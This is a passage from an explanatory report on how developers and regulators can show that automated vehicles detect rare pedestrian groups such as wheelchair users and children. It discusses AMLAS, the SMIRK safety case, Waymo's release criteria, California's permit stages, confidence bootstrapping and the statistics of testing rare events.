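and exposure drops out. Applying the 10⁻⁸ from step 3 to everyone gives a permitted miss rate of one in 200,000 for wheelchair users too, however few of them there are. If a missed wheelchair user were twice as likely to die as another pedestrian, perhaps because it is harder to jump aside, the limit would tighten to one in 400,000. A developer could instead require only that the system do no worse than human drivers for each group, which would give one in 5,000 here. That would satisfy the relative test in the argument about errors concentrated on one group, although it is 40 times looser than the limit for pedestrians as a whole.

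*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that developers use both a global criterion for the vehicle's total risk and separate criteria for particular scenarios. A limit for encounters with wheelchair users would be a scenario criterion. Somebody has to choose the scenarios, however, and a fleet that meets a group 500 times a year could not come close to confirming a limit of one in 200,000 from its driving record.

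*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that even a system that behaves exactly as specified leaves some residual risk. In this example, the developer has decided in advance to accept one death every ten years from missed pedestrians.

### AMLAS and the argument for a learned component

Once perception has a numerical requirement, the developer has to show that the trained software meets it. Reviewers can't do this by reading the code, because the rules that a neural network uses to recognise people are spread over millions of numbers. The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme published a method in 2021 called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

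1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what operating conditions.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements, such as a maximum miss rate within 50 metres.
3. Specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
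6. Install it in the full system and test that system in its operating conditions.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and the method calls for 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence. Developers set out the arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with a broad claim at the top, such as "the component meets its safety requirements in this ODD". The claim branches into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. A reviewer can follow the branches down and check whether the evidence supports the claim above it.

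Stage 3 matters most for rare groups. Borg and colleagues required their data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. If wheelchair users occur in the ODD, a set of images without them would be incomplete, even if every label were correct.

AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. Other engineers have to establish that beforehand, using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A developer could therefore give its detector the limit of one in ten from the table above, follow all six stages properly, and end up with a sound argument that the detector meets a bad requirement.

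### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

Companies rarely publish their full safety cases. In 2022, Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, along with its code and data. They believed it was the first complete and open safety case for a machine-learning component in driver assistance. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. It assists a human driver and can only brake, so it is not an ADS.

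A radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, then rejects images that look too different from the training data. If the object passes both checks and a final set of simple rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The filter is there because SMIRK has two hazards, and reducing one can increase the other. It can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake suddenly for something that isn't one, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. That rating would not hold in a driverless car, where the same miss would be a more serious hazard.

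#### Requirements and data

SMIRK's ODD is a rural road on a clear day, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within it, the main requirements on perception are:

- It identifies at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses no more than 7% within 50 metres, counted per image.
- It produces false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
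- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian no more than once.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false detections. They didn't calculate any of these figures from an acceptable number of deaths. The last requirement sensibly guards against runs of misses, which a per-image average would hide.

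Other requirements cover appearance. The component must identify upright pedestrians whatever their size or clothing, but Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK isn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road. Wheelchair users are seated, so SMIRK could miss all of them and still meet its requirements.

The data specification requires every type of pedestrian in the ODD, at all angles, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds up to 15 km/h, with a fair representation of gender and age. The simulator had only eight suitable figures, including one child (a boy) and one road worker (a man). Borg and colleagues ran each figure through 616 scenarios. They used three of the adults for development and two for internal testing, and kept a businesswoman, the child and the road worker for final verification. The network had therefore never trained on a child or a road worker, which made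 the final test harder and more informative.

#### Results by slice

A separate team of engineers tested the component on about 203,000 verification images with a pedestrian in them. The table shows how many of these it missed across all distances, with and without the anomaly filter.

| Slice | Images | Missed without filter | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
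| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

The overall results for the child look the worst of the three figures, but nearly all the misses were at more than 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels and the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, the complete component missed the child in only 0.6% of images. That is a good result for a network that had never trained on images of children, although a single computer model of a boy can't represent the variety of real children.

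The problem with the road worker is more serious. The network recognised him almost every time, but the filter then rejected thousands of these correct detections, probably because he didn't look enough like the three adults in the training data. The early system's trouble with yellow clothing was the same kind of failure. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so a single bad image can prevent braking.

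Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. Its average miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2%, below the 7% limit. But their counts show that every miss the filter added was within 50 metres. The worker appears in about 29,000 of the images at that range, so the component missed him in nearly 9% of them, which is above the limit. They checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and the component met it.

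The requirement on sequences allows more than one miss in up to 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3%. The component missed more than once in 2.3% of them, so it passed the test without meeting the requirement.

The filter reduced false detections from 0.21% of images, over twice the limit, to 0.015%. It made SMIRK less likely to brake for cones and pyramids, but also more likely to miss a road worker.

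Tests of the whole system didn't reveal this. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. It hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the person within 20 metres of the car. Only four scenarios involved the road worker, and Borg and colleagues ran each twice, with slightly different settings. Even if SMIRK failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would have about an even chance of passing all eight runs.

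#### What Borg and colleagues admit

SMIRK's developers acknowledge many of the limits. All the images come from a simulator in which little varies except the clouds, so they contain few objects that the network might mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The anomaly filter was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off within 10 metres. They had not analysed how much of the argument would carry over to a real car, and they warn that nobody should ever install SMIRK in one.

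Their industrial partners were also very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, so the published version mostly doesn't say who did what. This helps explain why few open safety cases exist for commercial vehicles, whose makers have much more to lose.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo has published the outline of its method but not the evidence. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases new software. Some measure performance, such as predicted collisions per million miles compared with the rate for human drivers. Others concern whether the company has completed its processes, such as analysing hazards, fixing bugs and resolving every risk above "very low" within a set time.

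Two of the criteria are directly relevant to rare cases. One covers vulnerable road users, who in Waymo's definition include pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Reviewers compare the system's performance near these people with context-dependent targets and examine clusters of notable events. The published description doesn't divide pedestrians any further, so readers can't tell whether Waymo has a separate target for children or wheelchair users.

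The other criterion concerns situations that could cause severe injuries. Waymo checks how many of the foreseeable ones its tests cover and how the car performs in them. It also tracks how quickly it discovers new ones. If testers keep finding them at a steady rate, many more probably remain. Tracking this rate is a practical way to monitor the "unknown and hazardous" class in ISO 21448, and it is also relevant to Koopman's question of whether the tail is heavy.

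The paper contains no numerical targets. It also rejects the idea behind the derivation above, at least for the vehicle as a whole, because Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one figure. Waymo's reviewers instead judge the twelve results together, and no criterion has formal priority. A committee of senior leaders recommends a decision and a safety board makes it. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage.

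This approach has an advantage over a single score, because a strong result on ordinary collisions doesn't automatically cancel a weak one on vulnerable road users. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a deployment. But the approach doesn't let an outsider predict what the board would do about a system that misses one wheelchair user in 500. The company sets the targets, measures the results and weighs them, and its own staff provide the independent checks that the paper describes.

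### Does conformity show that a car handles rare cases?

SMIRK's safety case followed a recognised method, with formal inspections of its requirements and data, separate verification, and results for each slice. Its conclusion was still that all the requirements were met, although one of three test figures exceeded the limit on misses. Following a recognised method is therefore weak evidence about any particular rare case.

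The standards also have gaps. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448 relies on developers being able to write a complete enough specification before deployment, which is doubtful if there are 100,000 kinds of surprise. UL 4600 lets whoever writes a safety case define what "safe" means in it. And because the standards leave numerical limits to the developer, two companies could both conform while one permits 200 times as many missed wheelchair users as the other. The choice above between a share of deaths and a limit per encounter made the same difference.

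Defenders of the standards can argue that SMIRK supports them. The road worker's results are visible only because the method required verification on fresh data, and because Borg and colleagues chose to report results by slice and publish the counts. If a company with no such process had reported only an average, the problem would have stayed hidden. On this view, the mistake was in the review, and a better reviewer would have caught the problem.

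The standards set requirements for how the car performs as well as for the development process. ISO 21448 requires a developer to estimate the residual risk from unknown situations and to keep changing the system if that risk is too high. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* likewise requires enough confidence that unknown scenarios won't break any acceptance criterion. A developer can meet these requirements only if they have a way to estimate the risk from situations that nobody has seen.

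A general standard could not easily set one miss rate for all systems, because a parking system at walking pace and a robotaxi on a fast road have different exposures and different chances of killing someone they miss. Favarò and colleagues agree that the industry and regulators will need common minimum benchmarks, but argue that they must first settle which measurements to use. That order is reasonable, but in the meantime each company is left to judge its own safety, and Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

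*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that engineers had trouble defining when an ADS is safe enough. None reported a generally effective way to argue that a learned component is safe. The study concludes that the hardest part is deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, rather than producing more of it.

For a rare group, a reviewer can make that decision easier by asking for four figures that conformity alone doesn't guarantee: the permitted miss rate for the group, the exposure on which that rate is based, the measured miss rate, and the number of separate people in the test. The last is easy to overlook, but it matters because many images can show the same person. SMIRK's 67,534 images of children, for example, all show one boy. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) recommends stating beside each result how well the data cover that slice.

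## Deploying under limits, or waiting, while rare cases remain untested

A regulator who finds the evidence on a rare case too thin can let a few cars drive in easy conditions and relax those limits as evidence comes in. Or the regulator can keep driverless cars off public roads until their maker produces the missing evidence some other way.

Supporters of limited deployment only have to show that a small fleet is unlikely to hurt anyone over the next few months, which is much easier than showing that a car is safe enough for general use. The driving then provides evidence that simulators and test tracks can't, and any fault the developer has overlooked is present in only a few cars.

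### What each limit does

Each limit lowers exposure, the failure rate or the severity of the harm.

Restricting the ODD lowers exposure. If a company hasn't tested its cars in snow, it can keep them parked when snow is forecast, so their failure rate in snow doesn't matter. The restriction can also take effect before the software is fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

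A small fleet also exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault. Suppose a fault injures one person every 2 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. Ten cars would injure someone about once every four years, and 1,000 cars would injure 25 people a year. If the company needs a month after the first injury to find the fault and respond, the large fleet would injure about two more people in that time, and the small fleet almost certainly none. However, the fault would take much longer to appear in the small fleet.

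A lower speed reduces the severity of crashes, even in situations nobody has thought of. With firm braking (6 m/s²), a car stops from 20 mph in about 7 metres and from 30 mph in about 15. If the car starts braking 10 metres from a pedestrian, it stops in time from 20 mph but hits the person at about 17 mph if it was travelling at 30.

A safety driver prevents some of the software's mistakes from becoming crashes. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires this person to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over immediately. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal but doesn't steer or brake. That helps a car that has stopped at confusing road works, but it can't save a pedestrian whom the car still hasn't detected one second before impact.

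Finally, a car can stop when it can't continue safely. Engineers call this stable, stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. A stopped car still poses some risk because it can be in the way. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Future of Mobility*, the head of NHTSA complained that automated cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

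### How fast can the fleet grow?

Limited deployment needs a rule for when to relax the limits. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked one out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. In "confidence bootstrapping", as they call it, some initial confidence in the vehicle's safety justifies a little driving, and if nothing goes wrong, the added confidence justifies more.

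The method estimates the chance of getting through the next period without a mishap, which the assessor can define as a fatal crash, any crash or a near miss. It starts with P, the assessor's confidence before deployment that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. This confidence comes from simulation, track tests and design reviews.

With probability 1 − P, the system does have such a fault. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all the driving so far without a mishap. If the fleet now drives k times as far as it already has, the chance that a faulty system would get through both periods is x^(k+1). By Bayes' theorem, the chance of no mishap in the next period, given that there have been none so far, is

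C = (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value makes C lowest. This worst case is a fault of intermediate severity, because a severe fault would probably have caused a mishap already and a very mild one will probably cause none in the next period either. With x set to this value, C depends only on P and k.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident at the start and wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each new period. The worst x is then about 0.61 and k is 3, so in each new period the fleet can drive three times as far as it already has. Bishop and colleagues apply this to a fleet that starts with one car.

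| Month | Cars | Car-months driven so far | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

The rule would allow 12 cars in the third month, but the example uses nine. After that, the company could run nine cars for just over four months or 39 cars for one month.

Assurance is weakest in the first month, when there is no driving to learn from and the only protection is the initial 80%. The chance of a mishap could then be as high as 20%. An assessor who wants 90% from the beginning needs stronger evidence before the trial or a safety driver during it.

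A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. In another of the paper's examples, for vehicles in restricted places such as mines, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be 95% confident of no mishaps drops to 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

The method can't turn a short trial into strong evidence for a large fleet. To be 90% confident about future driving equal in amount to what the fleet has already done, the assessor has to start with 67% confidence. For 100 times as much driving, the assessor has to start with 89%, so nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the trial.

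Bishop and colleagues recommend this version only for the early deployment of cars meant for public roads. A single mishap eliminates the confidence, and a large fleet will eventually have one even if its cars are acceptably safe. They also warn that past driving has to resemble future driving. One test car can't cover every district that a later fleet will serve.

The calculation also limits only total mishaps, so a fleet that seldom meets wheelchair users could pass while detecting them badly. An assessor could correct this by applying the same rule to encounters with wheelchair users and counting every miss as a mishap, which would make the fleet's growth depend on the group with the least evidence. With the figures above, a fleet that had detected all of the first 20 wheelchair users it met could meet 60 more before the next review.

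### California's permit stages

California's rules require staged deployment, and the state revised them on 28 April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order of the permits. The figures below are for ordinary cars.

| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Test miles needed for the next step |
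|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | 50,000 |
| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 more |
| Driverless deployment | No | 25,000 more for each major expansion |

The miles have to cover the whole intended ODD. The developer also submits a safety case, and the DMV has to be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver but only six that have received permits to test without one.

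In the earlier example, a car met 20 wheelchair users in 4,000 hours of driving. At an average of 20 mph, 100,000 test miles would include about 25 of them, and a system that missed one in 500 would have about a 95% chance of missing none of the 25. The required mileage can reveal serious general problems, but it provides very little evidence about a small group such as wheelchair users.

After deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a new approval for seven kinds of change:

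- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as heavy rain
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

Fleet size is not on the list, so a company doesn't need an amended permit to go from 100 cars to 1,000, though it might describe its expected fleet in its safety case. But under confidence bootstrapping, the decision to expand should depend on the driving record so far.

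The DMV can, however, tighten the limits later. It can reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require drivers in the cars again, and it can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. In 2023 it ordered the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023). In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways after three cars entered a construction closure, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These powers let the state respond to a weakness without ending the whole service, but only after the weakness is visible.

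### Software updates

New driving software is the other change missing from California's list. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that updates, which may come every week, could each invalidate the experience gained before them.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking a priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The older feature had not caused this before, so a record of safe driving with earlier versions would not have revealed the problem.

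Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo identified the fault in October and finished installing a fix on 3,067 vehicles on 17 November. Nobody was hurt, but vehicles had driven with the fault for about two months in situations where children might be crossing.

A company can treat each software version as a new system and release it in stages. If it starts with 100 cars and follows the 80% and 90% figures above, it can install a new version on 300 cars in the second week, 1,200 in the third and all 3,000 in the fourth. A company that releases updates every week couldn't keep to this schedule unless it carried over some evidence from earlier versions. Bishop and colleagues allow this if the company can convincingly show that the change hasn't made the car less safe. The school-bus release shows how hard that is, because the fault came from an interaction between new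 prediction software and an old feature.

Evidence also loses value when driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a move to easier conditions, in which adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. Even then, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new ones.

### The case for waiting

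Limits reduce the number of people a faulty system can hurt, but they don't make it safer for the person in front of the car. If the software fails to detect one wheelchair user in 500, each wheelchair user it meets faces that risk, whether the company runs ten cars or 10,000. None of these wheelchair users agreed to take part in a trial. A company that wants to learn from unusual encounters could pay volunteers, use dummies on a test track, or keep a safety driver in the car.

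The other argument for waiting is that most safeguards depend on the software detecting a problem. If the software doesn't recognise an unfamiliar situation, the car may keep driving normally instead of slowing down, stopping or contacting a remote assistant, even though the limits were meant to cover that situation.

Some governments are waiting, though not always for these reasons. New York's governor proposed robotaxi pilots in January 2026 that would have excluded New York City and required local consent elsewhere. She withdrew the proposal in February because it was too controversial, according to Vital City.

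### Can a car tell when it has left its limits?

California requires developers to certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. This is realistic when the limit is a boundary on a map or a time of day, which the car can check without recognising anything on the road. A rule such as "no active road works" is harder to enforce because the car has to recognise the road works first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones partly because they failed to recognise the zones. If a car's weakness is perception, a limit that relies on perception may fail at the same moment.

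Recognition isn't enough either. The car in the flood recall did detect the water, but its response was wrong.

Developers can add a separate monitor that checks the main software and intervenes when something looks dangerous. The monitor can make two kinds of error: stopping the car unnecessarily, or failing to stop it when necessary. If records don't separate the two, four errors in 50,000 decisions might mean four needless stops or four missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

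A missed pedestrian is an especially hard error to catch, because a monitor that relies on the same detector will miss the pedestrian too. Supporters of limited deployment reasonably reply that a monitor with its own lidar could brake for a solid object without recognising it as a wheelchair. Bishop and colleagues agree that braking for a fixed obstacle is a simple function in principle, but they doubt that simple monitors can handle city traffic, where dangers are complex and cars also have to keep moving. A wheelchair user on the pavement isn't an obstacle until they turn into the road, and predicting that turn takes more than detecting a solid object.

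### Can limits exclude a group of people?

A company can choose which roads its cars use, but it can't keep children or wheelchair users off those roads. SMIRK's developers could leave seated pedestrians out of its requirements because it ran only in a simulator. A robotaxi company that excluded wheelchair users from its ODD could enforce that limit only by avoiding nearly every street where people walk.

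Limits on deployment can still reduce how often cars encounter a group such as schoolchildren. A school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and asked the company to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the cases came after Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates. Waymo refused the request because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining a further incident that happened on 12 January 2026, after Waymo's software recall.

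The district requested a sensible limit. School buses run at known times, so a pause of a few hours a day would have prevented most encounters with them while Waymo confirmed that its fix worked. The pause would not have protected children crossing the street at other times, such as on a Saturday.

Such limits reduce the number of people harmed, but they don't help a system pass the relative test, because each remaining encounter is as dangerous as before. A robotaxi that avoids places where a group is common, such as hospitals, is also less useful to people with limited mobility, who may need it most.

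If the operational design domain (ODD) can't exclude certain people, the useful limits are those that work in every encounter, such as a low speed or a safety driver.

### What to wait for

RAND tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting to deploy automated vehicles. Waiting until every rare case has been tested would mean waiting indefinitely, because there are too many of them. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to say what evidence would be enough to deploy.

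Before it removes the safety driver, a developer can fairly easily use track tests and supervised driving to report miss rates for children, wheelchair users and other groups it can name in advance. The delay may be short, and limits on deployment are little excuse for skipping the tests because they can't keep these people out of the car's way.

Waiting helps much less with situations that nobody has thought of, because a small supervised fleet could drive for years without encountering most of them. The case for limited deployment is stronger for these situations, provided that speeds are low, the fleet grows slowly and each software version starts on a few cars.

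California's DMV can already ask for any further information it considers necessary to assess safety, so it could require separate results for children and wheelchair users before it allows driverless testing. But a company could complete the required 100,000 miles without producing those results.

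## Can performance on rare cases be shown before deployment?

A regulator that asks for separate results on wheelchair users before a driverless test also has to say how many encounters are enough. A car might have about 25 during California's required test miles, which is far too few.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system misses each person with probability p, and one miss doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it detects all of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less and the system still detects everyone, a tester can reject p, or any higher miss rate, with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

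n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It follows that n trials without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The next table applies it to wheelchair users, assuming they make up 0.5% of pedestrian encounters, as in the invented fleet of 2,500 cars that meets 10 million pedestrians a year.

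| Miss rate to rule out | Clean encounters with wheelchair users | Random encounters with pedestrians | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (human drivers in the example) | 15,000 | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 200,000 (the limit derived from the EU's 10⁻⁷ figure) | 600,000 | 120 million | 12 years |

Even if the system detects everyone, the 25 encounters during California's test miles rule out only miss rates above about 11%.

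A system whose miss rate is below the limit can easily fail such a test. If the limit is one in 100,000 and the true miss rate is half that, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a miss. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one miss needs about 474,000 encounters.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated encounters with the same people are not. Suppose the software always misses one wheelchair user in 500 because of an unusual chair. A test with 100 volunteers who use wheelchairs has an 82% chance of including nobody the software misses, even if each volunteer crosses the road 3,000 times. Ruling out such a fault takes about 1,500 different people.

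### How many miles for the whole car?

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to entire cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked three questions, which people often leave out when quoting the answers.

| How many miles would it take, with 95% confidence, to… | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
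| show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if there are no failures? | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| show that a car 20% safer than people really is safer, with an 80% chance of success? | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first answer comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The second is much larger because the precision of a measured rate depends on the number of deaths observed. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

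Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Fleets are now larger. The 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would cover the same distances in about 15 months and 39 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. But a company can collect miles that quickly only after it has deployed the cars.

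*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model uses the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters for a young fleet with zero to ten fatal crashes. It has little effect on the estimates of 8.8 billion and 11 billion miles, which assume nearly 100 deaths, and none on the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution.

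Koopman's point that cars and their surroundings keep changing is a more serious objection. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher in London, agreed with it in December 2025 but still defended the calculation. If a company's mileage can't support its safety claim even when every mile counts fully, it certainly can't when the software keeps changing.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

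Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), 23 years before the RAND report. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives, and asked how far a period without failures should change that belief.

For an assessor who starts with no information, the chance that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after it has already run for t₀ without failing, is

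t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An assessor who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure would put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%, and of another 9,000 at 10%. Civil airliners have a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To put the chance of a billion more failure-free hours at even 50%, the same assessor would first need to see a billion such hours.

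An assessor who already has good reason to trust the system needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that reason, not from the tests. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000 hours, so they have to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual reasons could support so much trust:

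- **A good development process.** If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Four successes out of four give 83%.
- **Backup systems.** Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two programs are less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. Similarly, a pedestrian who is half hidden behind a van is hard for both a camera and a lidar to detect.
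- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real street.

They also found that fixing faults one at a time brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear first. During tests of one military-style command system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Software engineers had therefore seen something like Koopman's heavy tail long before commercial driverless rides began.

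A record with no failures can also hide disagreements about what a failure would mean. Salako and Muhammad compare four ways of assessing a safety monitor that all give the same result as long as the monitor makes no errors. Under one of them, a single error reduces confidence to zero, and no amount of later success can restore it. Regulators should therefore ask developers before the test how they will respond to a failure.

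Starting with no information is an extreme assumption, as Strigini accepts, because nobody builds a car without taking precautions. Confidence bootstrapping therefore starts from the assessor's earlier confidence. For a rare group, however, that confidence may come from data that barely include the group.

### Why rare events starve training and testing

Liu and Feng's explanation of the "curse of rarity" starts with how a neural network learns. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's internal numbers, and applies the average change. Suppose one example in a million shows a wheelchair user about to roll off a kerb. With batches of 1,000, only about one step in 1,000 includes such an example, and its effect is then averaged with those of 999 others.

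Liu and Feng compare training on all the data with training on only the rare, informative examples. If those examples make up one in 10ʳ of the data, training on all of it makes the variance of the average change at each step at least 10ʳ times larger. For one example in a million, the random error in each step is about 1,000 times larger, because random error is the square root of the variance. Existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, but ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one.

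The result assumes that a system learns almost nothing about the rare case from ordinary examples, which is too pessimistic for some cases. The network in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had never trained on a child but still detected one reliably within 80 metres, presumably because children look somewhat like adults. The assumption is more plausible for a combination that resembles nothing in the data.

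Rare events are also hard to test for, because random sampling seldom produces them. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that measuring the probability of a one-in-1,000 event with a relative error of 1% takes ten million random samples. An event 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many. Making the car safer makes testing harder, because engineers have fewer failures to study.

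Liu and Feng suggest three remedies. Developers can collect or generate more rare events, including near misses, so that the network learns from successful escapes as well as crashes. They can build models that generalise better, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. They can also keep the car out of danger with defensive driving rules and roadside sensors. The last two remedies might make the car safer, but testers would still need enough rare events to find out whether it was.

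### Looking for failures on purpose

The simplest way to get more rare events is to arrange them. A tester measuring the miss rate for wheelchair users can recruit wheelchair users, which reduces the encounters needed from 60 million to 300,000. At one crossing a minute on a test track, 300,000 encounters would take 5,000 hours, and the 15,000 needed to match human drivers in the example would take 250 hours. The developer can also record the sensor data and replay it through each new version of the perception software, as long as the sensors stay the same.

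Arranged encounters show how the system performs in the conditions the tester chose. If all the volunteers cross a dry track in daylight, the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a wet street at dusk.

Developers can also search their existing images for dangerous conditions. In August 2026, Hüger published a method called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). Engineers list dangerous conditions, with suggestions from a language model, and give each one a weight. A condition gets a higher weight if a miss would be more harmful, if it is more common, if people are harder to detect in it, or if a good average result would make users trust the system too much. Software then tags each image with the conditions that seem to apply, and testers start with the images that have the highest total weight.

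Hüger tried RISC on 1,000 camera frames of urban driving, using a small off-the-shelf pedestrian detector. The table compares three ways of choosing 200 of the frames.

| | Random choice | Simple human rules | RISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames exposing a critical failure | 34.0% | 35.0% | 98.5% |
| Frames tagged "small or distant pedestrian" | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Frames tagged "pedestrian close to or behind a vehicle" | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
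| Frames tagged "night" | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Frames tagged "glare" | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Pedestrians missed | 95.5% | 94.7% | 87.3% |

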